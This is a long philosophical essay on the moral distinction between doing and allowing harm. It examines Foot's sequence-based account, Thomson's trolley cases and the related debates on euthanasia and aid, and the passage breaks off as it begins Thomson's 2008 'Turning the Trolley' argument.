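# Doing and allowing harm: whether inaction needs less justification than action

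## What the distinction says and what depends on it

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose a swimmer holds a man's head under water until he drowns. Now suppose a bystander on a pier watches a stranger drown and does not throw him the rope lying at her feet. In both cases, the victim would have lived if the agent (the person whose conduct is in question) had behaved differently. But the swimmer did harm because he brought the death about, while the bystander allowed harm because she only failed to prevent it.

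Many people think the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally. This view is called the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. As Fiona Woollard states it in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, doing harm is harder to justify, other things being equal, than merely allowing it. An agent can sometimes be justified in allowing a person to suffer a harm, in order to avoid a loss to themselves or for the chance of producing a greater good, when the same reason would not justify bringing about that harm.

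The survey article *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* gives one example about personal sacrifice and one about the greater good. In the first, you may let Bob drown in a river if you would die saving him, but you may not push him in to save your own life. In the second, you can rescue either Fred and Frieda or George from a fire. You may leave George to die, but you may not run him over on the way to the other two, even if there is no other route. A person could accept the doctrine for one kind of case and doubt it for the other. Woollard treats the claim about personal sacrifice as the primary one, according to a review of her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

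The qualification "other things being equal" matters a good deal, and the two drownings above may not meet it. A man who holds someone under water presumably wants him dead, while the bystander may simply have frozen. A fair comparison holds fixed the harm, the motive and what the agent would have to sacrifice to avoid the harm. Woollard (2013) makes such a comparison in *If This Is My Body*. Bob has been bitten by a poisonous snake and will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Bob does not stop to put his car in its way. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob pushes it down the slope onto Victor. Bob has the same reason both times, and most people think it justifies driving on but not pushing the boulder. The doctrine is meant to capture judgements of this kind. It does not imply that every doing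 of harm is worse than every allowing, or that nobody may ever do harm.

Sarah McGrath argues that some behaviour both does and allows harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* put such behaviour outside the "allowing" half of the moral contrast, which covers only behaviour that "merely" allows harm.

### Worse, harder to justify, or alone in needing justification

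Arguments about the distinction may concern any of three claims: that doing harm is worse than allowing it, that doing harm is harder to justify, or that only doing harm needs justification. Only the second is the doctrine of doing and allowing.

The wording of the question shifts easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* now begins with the question whether there is "a moral difference" between doing and allowing harm. The earlier edition, first published in 2002, began with the question whether doing harm is worse. James Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) likewise argues that killing is not "in itself" worse than letting die.

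How much it takes to justify an act is a separate question from how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. Warren Quinn, one of the doctrine's main defenders, had an example of this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. You have a right that the police not enter your home without permission, and the same right against other citizens. The right against the police is easier to override, because the police more often have a good enough reason to come in. Yet when the police break in without a good reason, the wrong is at least as bad as an ordinary burglar's, and perhaps worse. Similarly, someone who lets a child drown for the sake of an inheritance may behave exactly as badly as someone who drowns the child. Drowning the child would have needed a much stronger justification, but neither person has anything like one.

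The claim that inaction never needs justification, which can be called the exemption of inaction, is much broader than the doctrine. The doctrine doesn't support it, because saying that one thing is harder to justify than another assumes that both can need justification. Defenders and critics of the doctrine agree on this. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the article that began the modern debate, observed that a man may murder his child by letting it starve as well as by poisoning it. Rachels, a critic of the doctrine, insisted that a doctor's decision to let a patient die is open to moral appraisal in the same way as a decision to kill.

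Still, there are omissions that nobody expects people to justify. Woollard told the interviewer Richard Marshall that she plainly has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody thinks they can require her to justify not running it. This example falls well short of showing that omissions in general need no justification.

### Neighbouring distinctions

Cases of doing harm tend to differ from cases of allowing harm in other ways too, and it is easy to credit the distinction with moral weight that belongs to one of those differences.

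The distinction between doing and allowing harm is most often confused with the distinction between intending and foreseeing it. Foot compares real merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with hypothetical unemployed gravediggers who pass on the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths and the merchants only foresee them, but both kill. A person can also intend a death while merely allowing it, like a relative who watches a child drown in order to inherit. The Doctrine of Double Effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm the agent only foresees, is therefore a separate principle.

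The distinction also doesn't depend on how hard a harm is to avoid. Refraining from killing is usually easy and rescue is often demanding, but throwing a life preserver takes only a moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where it is hard to avoid doing harm, in which a driver whose brakes have failed must cling to a tree to keep a light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian.

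The distinction between doing and allowing harm is separate from the distinction between making harm certain and leaving it possible, though the second may well matter morally. People confuse the two mainly in theology, where they sometimes say that God did not *make* a murder happen but "just allowed" it, meaning that God left it possible and did not make it certain. A poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals kills him if he dies, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. The only person who can water a plant guarantees its death by not watering it, but she still only lets it die.

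Blame is the most misleading of the four. Many people seem to classify conduct as killing partly because they disapprove of it. But if "doing" meant something like "objectionably bringing about", the doctrine would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. The definition would also misclassify ordinary cases. Killing in self-defence is still killing even when it is blameless, and parents who do not feed their children let them die, even though their conduct is appalling.

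An action is a bodily act such as pressing a switch or pushing a rock, and an inaction is the absence of one. This distinction coincides with the one between doing and allowing harm in the standard examples, where the swimmer acts and the bystander does not. Foot thought that the two distinctions differ in other cases, since an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance, and does not just allow it to be spoiled. Someone who cancels a direct debit to a charity performs an action, but in Marshall's interview with her, Woollard argues that the donor merely allows the resulting harm, because the donor only stops their own money from helping. Woollard takes a starker case from Jeff McMahan, in which a man who needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement snatches a wealthy stranger's wallet. The stranger who chases him and takes it back has acted, but has only allowed the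 disfigurement.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, states the whole thesis as the claim that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. The survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* calls it a mistake to treat action and inaction as interchangeable with doing and allowing, and objects that Quinn never explains what makes something an action. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels doubts that the notion of inaction is stable, because a man can insult someone by not shaking his hand, and whether he "did nothing" then depends on which description one picks.

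If Foot is right about the actor, a rule that excuses all inaction would excuse him, but a rule that excuses only allowing harm would not.

### Duties, constraints and options

A negative duty is a duty not to harm or interfere with someone, and a positive duty is a duty to provide aid, goods or services. Foot used this contrast to explain why doing and allowing differ. She took it from a jurisprudence textbook and broadened positive duties to include acts of charity, some of which nobody strictly owes to anyone.

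Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of conduct depends only on how good its outcomes are. In the version that matters most here, an act is permissible only if no available alternative would have turned out better. As Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, spells out, this requires each person to make the largest contribution to the overall good that they can, and there is no limit to the sacrifice that this might involve. (The agent's own well-being counts, but only as much as anyone else's.)

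Ordinary morality departs from consequentialism by including constraints and options. A constraint forbids an act even when the act would produce the better outcome. Suppose the only way to stop someone from killing two innocent people is to kill one innocent person yourself. Other things equal, a consequentialist will say that you should, while someone who believes in a constraint against killing will say that you should not. The overview *Deontology* notes that some philosophers take constraints to be absolute (Kant thought it wrong to lie even to prevent a murder), and that others would override them to avert a catastrophe. An option permits a person not to do what would produce the best outcome. For instance, she may keep some of her income when giving it away would do more good, and if she gives it away anyway, she does more than duty requires.

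In *Précis of The limits of morality*, Kagan (1991) says that his book *The Limits of Morality* argues against both beliefs. But a theory can accept one without the other. Samuel Scheffler has defended a theory with options and no constraints, arguing that morality should give some weight to what a person loses by making a sacrifice.

The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is related to constraints and options but is not the same as either. You exercise an option when you let Bob drown to save your own life, and that option does not extend to pushing him in for the same purpose. The prohibition on running over George to save two people is a constraint. But a constraint need not concern doing and allowing. Someone might hold that it is wrong to *intend* a death for the sake of a better outcome, whether the agent causes the death or allows it.

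A pro tanto reason always has some weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. If keeping a promise would hurt someone, the promise is still a reason to keep it, but the harm may be a stronger reason not to. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) states the doctrine as the claim that the pro tanto reason against doing harm is stronger than the one against merely allowing it. On this version there is a reason against each, and the dispute is about their relative strength.

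### What hangs on the answer

Much of the early argument was about euthanasia. In 1973 the American Medical Association issued a statement that condemned mercy killing but let the patient or family decide whether to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels criticized the statement using the case of a patient who is dying of throat cancer, in pain that nothing can relieve, and asks for an end to it. Withholding treatment may mean a slower and more painful death than a lethal injection would. If killing and letting die are morally equivalent, active euthanasia (killing the patient) is permissible whenever passive euthanasia (letting the patient die) is, and may be kinder.

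*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* argues that the doctrine implies a moral difference between active and passive euthanasia, but not that active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection, is wrong. This seems right. An act can be harder to justify and still be justified, and a patient who asks to die has removed what is normally the main objection to killing someone.

The stakes are larger for aid to distant strangers, if only because so many people are involved. Foot wrote that there is "surely something wrong with us" for letting people starve in India and Africa, but thought it nonsense to pretend this is morally the same as sending them poisoned food. Rachels replied that she had described what most people believe without showing that they are right. He thought the duty not to let people die is as strong as the duty not to kill them. He imagined a reader who has a spare sandwich and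 ignores a starving child in the same room, and argued that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes the affluent much better than that reader.

Equivalence alone does not settle how much anyone must give. One can equalise the two duties by raising the duty to save, as Rachels did, or by lowering the duty not to kill. The first of the two survey articles illustrates the choice with Foot's comparison between murdering someone for the money to buy a nice winter coat and withholding a donation to Oxfam to buy one. If the two are on a par, either buying the coat is indefensible and morality is far more demanding than people suppose, or the murder is much less serious than people think and morality is far more permissive.

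The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if there were no moral difference between doing and allowing harm, there should be no objection to bombing innocent civilians in war whenever that would minimise the total number of deaths. This does not quite follow, because someone who gave up the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing but kept the Doctrine of Double Effect could still object to a raid that aims at civilian deaths. They would find it harder to object to a factory raid that killed the same number of civilians as a side effect.

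The same gap appears in the argument over consequentialism. If the doctrine is true, and two equally bad outcomes can differ in how much it takes to justify them, then the consequentialist test for acts is wrong. (Rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the code of rules with the best expected results, may still be right, since a good code could well be stricter about killing than about failing to rescue.) If the doctrine is false, consequentialism does not immediately follow, because its opponents might appeal instead to intention, as the Doctrine of Double Effect does. Woollard argues that the loss of the doctrine should still worry them. To respect honesty, as opposed to minimising the amount of deception in the world, a person must refuse to lie even when lying would prevent more deception by others. That requirement makes sense only if her lies can be distinguished from the other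 deceptions she knowingly leaves in place, which takes a distinction like doing and allowing, or intending and foreseeing. Woollard also argues that anyone who accepts either doctrine, or a substitute for it, should accept some version of the other. If so, an opponent of consequentialism who gives up the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing without replacing it cannot rely on the Doctrine of Double Effect.

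## Foot: starting a harmful sequence or letting one run

Foot took up the distinction between doing and allowing harm because she wanted to replace the Doctrine of Double Effect. In her 1967 article, she says she once found the arguments for that doctrine conclusive. It seemed to explain why people give opposite verdicts on pairs of cases in which the same number of people live and die. The article explains the verdicts on several such pairs in another way.

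### Which duties conflict

In one case, rioters hold five hostages and threaten bloodshed unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Mahon (2021), in *Murderer At The Switch*, traces the example to a 1957 article against utilitarianism by H. J. McCloskey, whose version had a sheriff trying to prevent a racist riot.

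Foot compares the judge with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and everyone on the track he takes will die. Both the judge and the driver can save five people by killing one. Yet Foot thinks the driver clearly should steer towards the one man, while most people are appalled at the idea of framing someone. The corruption of justice can't be the whole explanation, because people are still horrified if a private individual kills someone and passes him off as the criminal.

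Another pair comes from medicine. Doctors are about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five more patients arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of it. Foot says the doctors should let the one patient die and save the five. But they may not kill a person to get "spare parts" for grafting, or to make a serum from his body, even if this would save just as many. (Foot never compared the organ case directly with the tram driver, as Mahon points out. That pairing comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson.)

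The Doctrine of Double Effect offers an explanation of the difference between the two cases. The judge needs the innocent person to die, while the driver only foresees a death. If the victim survived the hanging, the judge would have to have him killed some other way. If the man on the track found a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the driver would not get down and kill him.

Foot's own answer depends on which duties conflict. The driver has negative duties not to injure the five and not to injure the one. He can't fulfil both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a positive duty to rescue the hostages and a negative duty not to kill the innocent person. People do not, in general, have the same duty to help others as to refrain from injuring them, so we can't infer what the judge should do from what the driver should do. The doctors with the scarce drug are choosing whom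 to aid, so they can give it to the larger number. If they cut someone up for his organs, they would be injuring one person to aid others, as the judge would if he killed the innocent person.

Foot thought that even the strictest positive duties weigh less than negative ones. Parents must feed their children, but they may not commit murder to get the food. She concludes only that someone who rejects the Doctrine of Double Effect need not decide every case by the size of the evil. She does not claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, whatever the numbers.

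Her account also limits the power of people who make threats. Suppose a tyrant will torture five people unless you torture one. If you could rescue either the five or the one from torture, you should rescue the five. But it does not follow that you should torture the one yourself, because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them.

The verdict about the scarce drug is less secure than Foot assumed. In *Who is Wronged?*, a short reply printed directly after Foot's article, G. E. M. Anscombe argued that the doctors could give the whole dose to the single patient without wronging anybody. All six patients could complain if the drug went unused, but if the doctors gave it to someone who needed it, none of the others could say that the doctors owed it to them. Anscombe accepted that the larger number is a good reason to choose the five, but not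 that the doctors act badly if they save the one instead. Foot's contrast survives this objection because it requires only that the doctors *may* let the one patient die.

So far, Foot's explanation and the Doctrine of Double Effect give the same verdicts. To separate them, Foot imagines a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas. The process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect of no use to anyone, like the death of the patient who goes without the scarce drug. But Foot thinks the hospital may not make the gas. On her account, this is because the hospital would be inflicting an injury in order to bring aid. This seems to me the best argument in the article, because the gas and drug cases involve the same number of deaths and no intention to kill.

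The explanation of the tram driver's case is less secure because it assumes that the driver will kill the five if he doesn't steer away. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) agrees that he will, but notes that he would do so by "just sitting there, doing nothing". She admits it is hard to say what makes this a killing. If she and Foot are right, a person can violate a negative duty through inaction, and the exemption for inaction would excuse a driver who stays in his seat and runs over five people.

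Thomson also shows that someone who must kill either one person or five is not always permitted to kill the one. She imagines a surgeon who poisons five patients because he stands to inherit from them, and then repents. He can save them only by killing a healthy young man for his organs. If he does nothing, the five will die and he will have killed them all. If he operates, he will have killed only one person, but he still may not operate. As a repair, Thomson suggests comparing only what the agent would be doing here and now. The surgeon has already given the poison, so his present choice is between killing one person and failing to save five. This gives the right verdict, though Thomson wonders why the present tense should matter so much.

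### Being "the agent" of a harm

Foot said little in her 1967 article about what makes something a doing or an allowing. Bernard Williams noted that she was mainly concerned with organising moral beliefs around the distinction rather than analysing it. She offered a fuller analysis in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984).

Foot first sets aside the words "killing" and "letting die", because they do not quite capture the right distinction. Someone who has a rival killed has not strictly killed him, but this seems just as bad. A doctor who turns off a respirator might count as killing the patient, although Foot sees no moral difference between this and allowing the patient to die. She therefore introduces her own term, asking whether a person is "the agent" of a harm.

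To find the agent of a harm, we first identify the sequence of events that led to it, much as a coroner does in saying what a person died of. Then we ask who started that sequence. Someone who kills a man by putting poison in his drink is the agent of his death, but a passer-by who could have treated a man's fatal illness and didn't is not the agent of that death.

The method does not work in every case. Foot mentions a lawyers' example in which a man travels into the desert with two enemies. One bores a hole in his water barrel and the other fills it with brine, so no single fatal sequence stands out. She also grants that there are problems about sequences that are harmful only because of special circumstances, or that continue only because of something somebody did. She is content to leave some of these cases unsettled because our moral judgements about them may be just as uncertain.

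In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, Woollard (2008) gathers from Foot's papers of 1967, 1984 and 1985 four ways an agent can be related to a harmful sequence.

| Relation | What it involves | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Setting the sequence going | Poisoning someone's drink | Doing |
| Sustaining | Keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped | Giving a slowing boulder another push towards someone | Doing |
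| Enabling | Removing an obstacle that was holding it back | Pulling out a plug so that water flows | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Not stopping it when one could | Failing to warn someone who is walking into a trap | Allowing |

Foot mentions sustaining only in passing in her 1984 essay. In a 1985 footnote, which Woollard quotes, she explained that a person who keeps a sequence going starts "a new stage" of it. Enabling is the most disputed of the four, because taking away a falling person's safety net looks more like killing than letting die.

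Woollard thinks the grouping makes sense if we ask whether the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence. The poisoner's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the death. Someone who fails to give a warning affects whether the victim reaches the trap, but the steps that take him there would be the same if nobody else were around. Woollard considers this the most fruitful reading of Foot, but an incomplete one, because Foot never explains what makes something part of a sequence.

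### The absent actor and the daily respirator

Foot's distinction differs from the one between action and inaction. Pulling out a plug is an action, but on her account it only allows the water to flow. Forbearing to prevent requires an omission (a failure to act), but Foot says there is no other general link between omitting and allowing.

The absent actor is her example of the opposite mismatch. Nothing was threatening the performance before he stayed away, so there was no harmful sequence for him to let run. Woollard suggests that we can think of him as starting a very short one by his omission.

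The respirator example supports the same conclusion. If doctors had to switch the machine on every morning, they could end treatment by not pressing a switch, whereas now they have to press one. Foot thinks the moral problem would be the same. That is hard to deny, since it would be odd if ending treatment were easier to justify when the machine had a timer.

The actor's case is harder to assess, especially when compared with one Quinn devised as an objection to Foot. A man has always lit his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel, though he never promised to. One day he has to leave at once to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man seems to have let his neighbour die. But it is odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the emergency, so Foot's account appears to make the man a killer.

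Samuel Rickless replied that the worsening weather, the neighbour's frailty and his inability to light the furnace had together been a threat all along, which the man had been holding off. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* adds that the sequence must be suitably independent of you, but need not have begun already. If you know that a boulder will crush a trapped man in the afternoon, and you drive past him that morning, you still only allow his death.

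But why is the neighbour's death independent of the man who stays away, when the ruined performance is not independent of the actor? Both fail to do what everyone expected. One difference is that the actor had presumably agreed to appear, whereas Quinn stipulates that the helpful man made no promise. If this difference decides the matter, we need to know what the actor owed before we can say what he did. Foot's account would then rely on a moral judgement to draw a distinction that was supposed to help explain our moral judgements. Quinn had a different worry, that Foot could stipulate that some earlier sequence was really responsible whenever a death seems to result from a failure to help, but would then be making inaction the basic notion after all.

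### Two rescues and two kinds of right

Foot's main illustration in 1984 is a pair of stories, Rescue I and Rescue II. In Rescue I, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. They hear of one person who needs rescuing from some other disaster, but they have no time to spare, so they leave him to die. In Rescue II, the one person is trapped on the narrow, rocky road to the shore, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. If they stop, he will be all right, but the five will drown.

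Foot thinks the rescuers may drive on in Rescue I but not in Rescue II. In both stories, the five live and the one dies if they drive on, and the reverse happens if they don't. The rescuers also have the same good motive in both, and they do not aim at the man's death even when they drive over him. They are active in Rescue I too, driving as hard as they can. But in Rescue II the man is in danger only from the rescuers, so they would start the sequence that kills him by driving on.

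Someone could accept both verdicts and still wonder why the origin of a sequence should matter so much. Foot wrote that the distinction can't be "a magical difference", and that calling it an ultimate moral fact satisfies nobody.

Her explanation is based on rights. Negative duties correspond to rights against interference, and positive duties correspond to rights to goods or services. Special circumstances can override either kind of right. For example, it may be permissible to destroy someone's house to stop a fire from spreading, or to break a promise of help for a similar reason. But it typically takes more to override a right against interference than a right to aid.

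To violate a right against interference, a person must interfere, and Foot says that interfering implies breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one. Failing to save someone does not usually do that. So a person's right against interference can still stand when he has no right to our help, or when that right has been overridden. In those situations we may not start a fatal sequence, but we may let one continue.

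Foot thinks such situations are common. We may not take a stranger's property, but we don't generally have to help him keep it, even if he would lose just as much either way. In Rescue I, the needs of the five override whatever claim the single person has to the rescuers' time, but in Rescue II they don't override his right not to be run over.

This also explains why the distinction sometimes seems to make no difference. When nothing overrides a strict positive duty, breaking it may be as bad as breaking a negative duty. Foot gives this answer to Rachels's example of a child left to drown in a bathtub.

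The weak point is the claim that rights against interference are harder to override than rights to aid. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* agrees that they seem to be, but objects that this intuition is very close to the one it is meant to explain, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot's property example avoids comparing the strength of two rights by assuming that the stranger has no right to our help at all. But a critic like Rachels, who thinks the duty to save lives is as strong as the duty not to kill, will not grant that assumption when a life is at stake.

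Foot's argument has a further gap, which affects harm done through inaction. She argues that interference involves starting a sequence, but she does not show that everyone who starts a harmful sequence interferes with someone. The absent actor spoils the performance by failing to provide a service, so the duty he breaks looks like a positive one. If so, he does harm without violating a right against interference, and the argument gives no reason to think his conduct is especially hard to justify.

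### Letting a beggar die

Foot herself raised some of the hardest cases for her account. In one, a person considers giving food to a beggar but decides against it because researchers need bodies, and the beggar starves. Nobody started a fatal sequence, yet letting him starve seems as impermissible as killing him for the same purpose.

In 1967 Foot suggested that we are inclined to see letting a starving beggar die as the violation of a negative duty. That doesn't fit her later argument, because withholding food from him does not interfere in any sequence of events. By 1984 she instead held that letting him die is wrong because the person withholding the food deliberately intends something bad for him, and someone with that intention cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not originate the evil.

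Foot thought the distinction can still matter when a person intends the outcome they allow. Suppose a man owns something that does him nothing but harm. It may be wrong to take it from him. But if he is about to lose it, you may reasonably decline to recover it for him, even if you decline because you want him to lose it. Losing it would not harm him, so you intend nothing bad.

This explanation is better than the earlier one, but it brings back part of the doctrine that Foot set out to replace. In 1967 she gave the distinction between intending and foreseeing only a "quite subsidiary role". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), by 1985 she was defending a version of the Doctrine of Double Effect alongside the distinction between doing and allowing. She used that version to explain why doctors may not withhold a drug from a patient in order to use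 his organs after he dies. On her later view, then, merely failing to help can be about as hard to justify as killing.

### Diverting a tram or a flood

The tram causes more trouble once the person making the choice is no longer the driver. In the 1984 version, a tram is running towards five people, and someone beside the track can switch the points and send it towards one person instead. If he leaves the points alone, he only allows the five to die. The one man's right against interference should therefore protect him, just as the right of the patient who can't be moved prevents the hospital from making the gas. Mahon reads Foot's 1967 principles in this way, and concludes that they forbid anyone but the driver to turn the tram. (Thomson built her famous bystander case on this difficulty.)

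Foot nevertheless thinks the man at the points should switch them. She calls this a special case because he diverts a fatal sequence rather than starting a new one. Similarly, she says we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people than the flood. But if a flood is already coming, we may divert it to where fewer people will drown.

The exception has some basis in Foot's account. If interference means breaking into one sequence and starting another, a person who switches the points may seem to do only the first. But the man on the side track was safe until then, and Foot describes him as "newly in danger", so a diverted tram intrudes on him as much as a new one would.

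In an example of Woollard's, a heavy rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, where it might take either the empty branch or the one in which a man is trapped. Jones pushes it towards the man, who is crushed to death. Jones did not set the rock rolling, but he surely does harm rather than merely allowing it. So an account like Foot's has to count sustaining a sequence, as well as starting one, as doing harm. But the person at the points does much the same to the man on the side track, so if Jones is the agent of a death, it is hard to see why that person isn't.

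Foot could accept this and say that diverting a threat is a kind of doing harm that needs less justification, but it must still need some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a test by Frances Kamm in which there are five people on each track. If diverting a threat were no harder to justify than letting it continue, it would not matter whether a bystander turned the trolley, but turning it clearly seems wrong. So the man on the side track keeps some protection against diverted trams, and Foot needs to explain why saving five people overrides his protection but not that of the man on the road in Rescue II.

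Foot's best explanation may be that a person who diverts a flood only decides who will suffer from an existing danger, while a person who starts a flood to stop a fire adds a second danger. This difference is real and fits both of her verdicts, but it concerns how to distribute an existing danger. Her argument from rights does not explain why a man's right against interference should be easier to override because the tram was already heading for somebody else.

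## Thomson: the bystander at the switch and a change of mind

Foot also used her account of harmful sequences to answer Thomson's famous argument about abortion. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Thomson grants for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person with a right to life. She imagines that you wake up in bed beside an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney disease. Only you have the right blood type to help him, so a society of music lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours. He will recover if you stay for nine months and die if you unplug yourself. Thomson thinks that staying would be very kind, but that you may leave. As Philosophy Talk's *Judith Jarvis Thomson* (2025) sums up her view, having a right to life does not give anyone the right to survive by using another person's body.

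Thomson was willing to call unplugging yourself a killing, though not an unjust one. Foot disagreed in 1984, arguing that the violinist is already dying of his disease and that you only remove what was holding the disease back. She argued that a fetus is in no such danger. It depends on its mother as children depend on their parents for food, and an abortion starts the sequence that ends in its death. On her account, the permission to unplug the violinist therefore doesn't extend to abortion.

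This reply assumes that depending on someone is different from being in danger, a distinction that also caused difficulty in the case of the elderly neighbour and his furnace. If the neighbour was under threat all along, as Rickless argued, then a fetus's inability to survive alone looks like a threat that the pregnancy holds off. Ending the pregnancy would then allow the fetus to die from that threat, at least where the method removes the fetus without killing it first. Foot needs some reason to treat the fetus's dependence differently from the neighbour's.

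### Four people who could save five

Thomson gave the trolley problem its name in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). The course handout *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022) sets out her cases. David is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs, and Edward is the trolley driver from Foot's example. Thomson asked why Edward may turn his trolley when David may not operate. Foot's answer was that Edward, unlike David, would kill five people if he didn't turn.

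Frank is a passenger on a trolley. The driver shouts that the brakes have failed, then dies of shock. Frank can turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. Thomson thinks that because Frank hasn't been driving, he will let the five die, rather than kill them, if he does nothing. Like David, he must choose between killing one person and letting five die. Yet it seems permissible for Frank to turn the trolley.

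George is on a footbridge above the track. He can stop the trolley only by pushing a very heavy man into its path. He too must kill one person or let five die, but most people think he must not push.

If all we know is that someone must either kill one person or let five die, we can't yet say what he may do. Frank and George both fit that description, but the usual verdicts on them are opposite. These verdicts are compatible with killing being worse than letting die, and Thomson thought some version of that thesis was probably true. But she thought nobody could apply it to a hard case without looking at the details, such as what threatens whom and what claims people have against the threat.

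Another pair of cases suggests which details matter. In each, a nuclear missile is heading for New York. In the first, President Harry can deflect it onto Worcester, a much smaller city. In the second, President Irving can save New York only by launching one of his own missiles at Worcester. Thomson thinks that Harry may deflect the missile but Irving may not launch one, although both acts would destroy Worcester.

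Thomson's explanation starts with a case about distributing a benefit. A "Health-Pebble" that cures any illness is drifting towards one dying person on a beach. He needs all of it, while each of five others needs only a fifth. If he has no greater claim to the pebble than they do, he can't complain if a swimmer diverts it to them, but he can complain if the swimmer does something to *him*. Thomson treats threats the same way. Edward, Frank and Harry redirect something that was going to do harm anyway, but George would have to do something to the man on the footbridge, and David to his healthy patient.

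The condition about equal claims also matters. Suppose the five on the track are workers who know the risks and get extra pay for them, while the man on the other track is eating lunch at a picnic spot that the mayor has guaranteed is safe from trolleys. His claim not to be hit is stronger than theirs. According to the handout, this may make it permissible for the driver to do nothing and kill the five. So the proposal departs from Foot's rule that a driver should do the least injury he can, and from her explanation of the surgeon's case.

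### The bystander at the switch

Thomson later wrote that she had been "blundering around in the dark" in the 1976 paper. In 1985 she replaced the passenger with a bystander with no connection to the trolley. The driver has seen the five, stamped on the brakes and fainted when they failed. You are strolling by the track, next to a switch that will send the trolley towards one workman.

The bystander's case is a cleaner counterexample than Frank's, because someone might argue that a passenger who can steer has in effect become the driver. The bystander isn't driving, so she lets five people die if she leaves the switch alone, and kills one if she throws it. Thomson thought she was permitted to throw it. If Thomson is right, killing one person can't always be worse than letting five die, and Foot can't use that claim to explain why the surgeon must not operate. Thomson didn't argue for her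 verdict at any length. She reported it as her own feeling and admitted that people may be less comfortable with it than with the verdict in the driver's case.

She then considered the idea that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not. One test is to imagine that the victim vanishes just before the agent acts. The surgeon could not save the five, because he needs the young man's organs, but the bystander could still turn the trolley onto an empty track.

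Thomson objects with a case in which the side track loops back to join the main one. The five are thin, but together their bodies would stop a trolley coming from one direction. The man on the side track is fat enough to stop it coming from the other. If he weren't there, the trolley would go round the loop and hit the five, so the bystander needs him there to save them. Thomson thinks the bystander may still turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference.

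That is a weak argument for an important verdict. With the extra track, the man's body saves the five by stopping the trolley, which is what matters to anyone who objects to using people. Thomson acknowledged that some people feel more uneasy about the loop than about the original case, but she gave them little reason to set that feeling aside.

Thomson's own solution allows someone to save five people even though one other person will die, if two conditions hold. The agent must save the five by shifting an existing threat from them to the one person, and the means of shifting it must not themselves infringe a stringent right of that person.

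The surgeon fails the condition about existing threats because he does not redirect the organ failure that threatens his patients. Someone also fails it if they stop a ceiling from falling on five convalescents by pumping a support mechanism that releases lethal fumes into another patient's room. But if fumes from the building next door are already drifting towards the five, Thomson thinks we may deflect them towards the one.

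George does make the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but he does it by toppling a man off a bridge, which infringes the man's rights even if the trolley somehow misses him. By contrast, sending a trolley down a side track wrongs nobody if it misses the workman there. The same objection applies if George merely wobbles the handrail the man is leaning on. Wobbling a handrail isn't wrong in itself, but here it redirects the threat only by toppling the man, so Thomson counts the toppling among George's means.

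Thomson restricted the condition to stringent rights because of cases like one in which the bystander must take the workman's nail file to work the switch. Other people assured her that this was clearly permissible, and she accepted it with some reluctance. She also considered a version of the picnic case in which the mayor himself is at the switch. She thought he plainly may not turn the trolley onto a man who is there because of the mayor's guarantee, and was surprised that some people thought he may.

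This proposal sorts the cases well, but its justification is thin. Thomson called it a "distributive exemption" from the usual ban on killing one person to save five, and said it was unclear to her why such an exemption should exist. Foot's permission to divert a flood also lacks a clear justification.

Thomson also suspected that the bystander infringes the workman's right to life even when she acts permissibly, because he did not volunteer to die and she "volunteered it for him". In 1985 she used this thought to explain why some people feel uneasy about turning the switch, and in 2008 she made it part of an argument that the bystander must not turn it.

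### Turning the trolley on oneself

Thomson presents the new argument in *Turning the Trolley* (2008). She adds a third track, on which the bystander himself is standing. He can throw the switch to the right and kill the workman, throw it to the left and kill himself, or do nothing and let the five die. Kamm (2013) reconstructs the argument with extensive quotation in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, and it runs roughly as follows.

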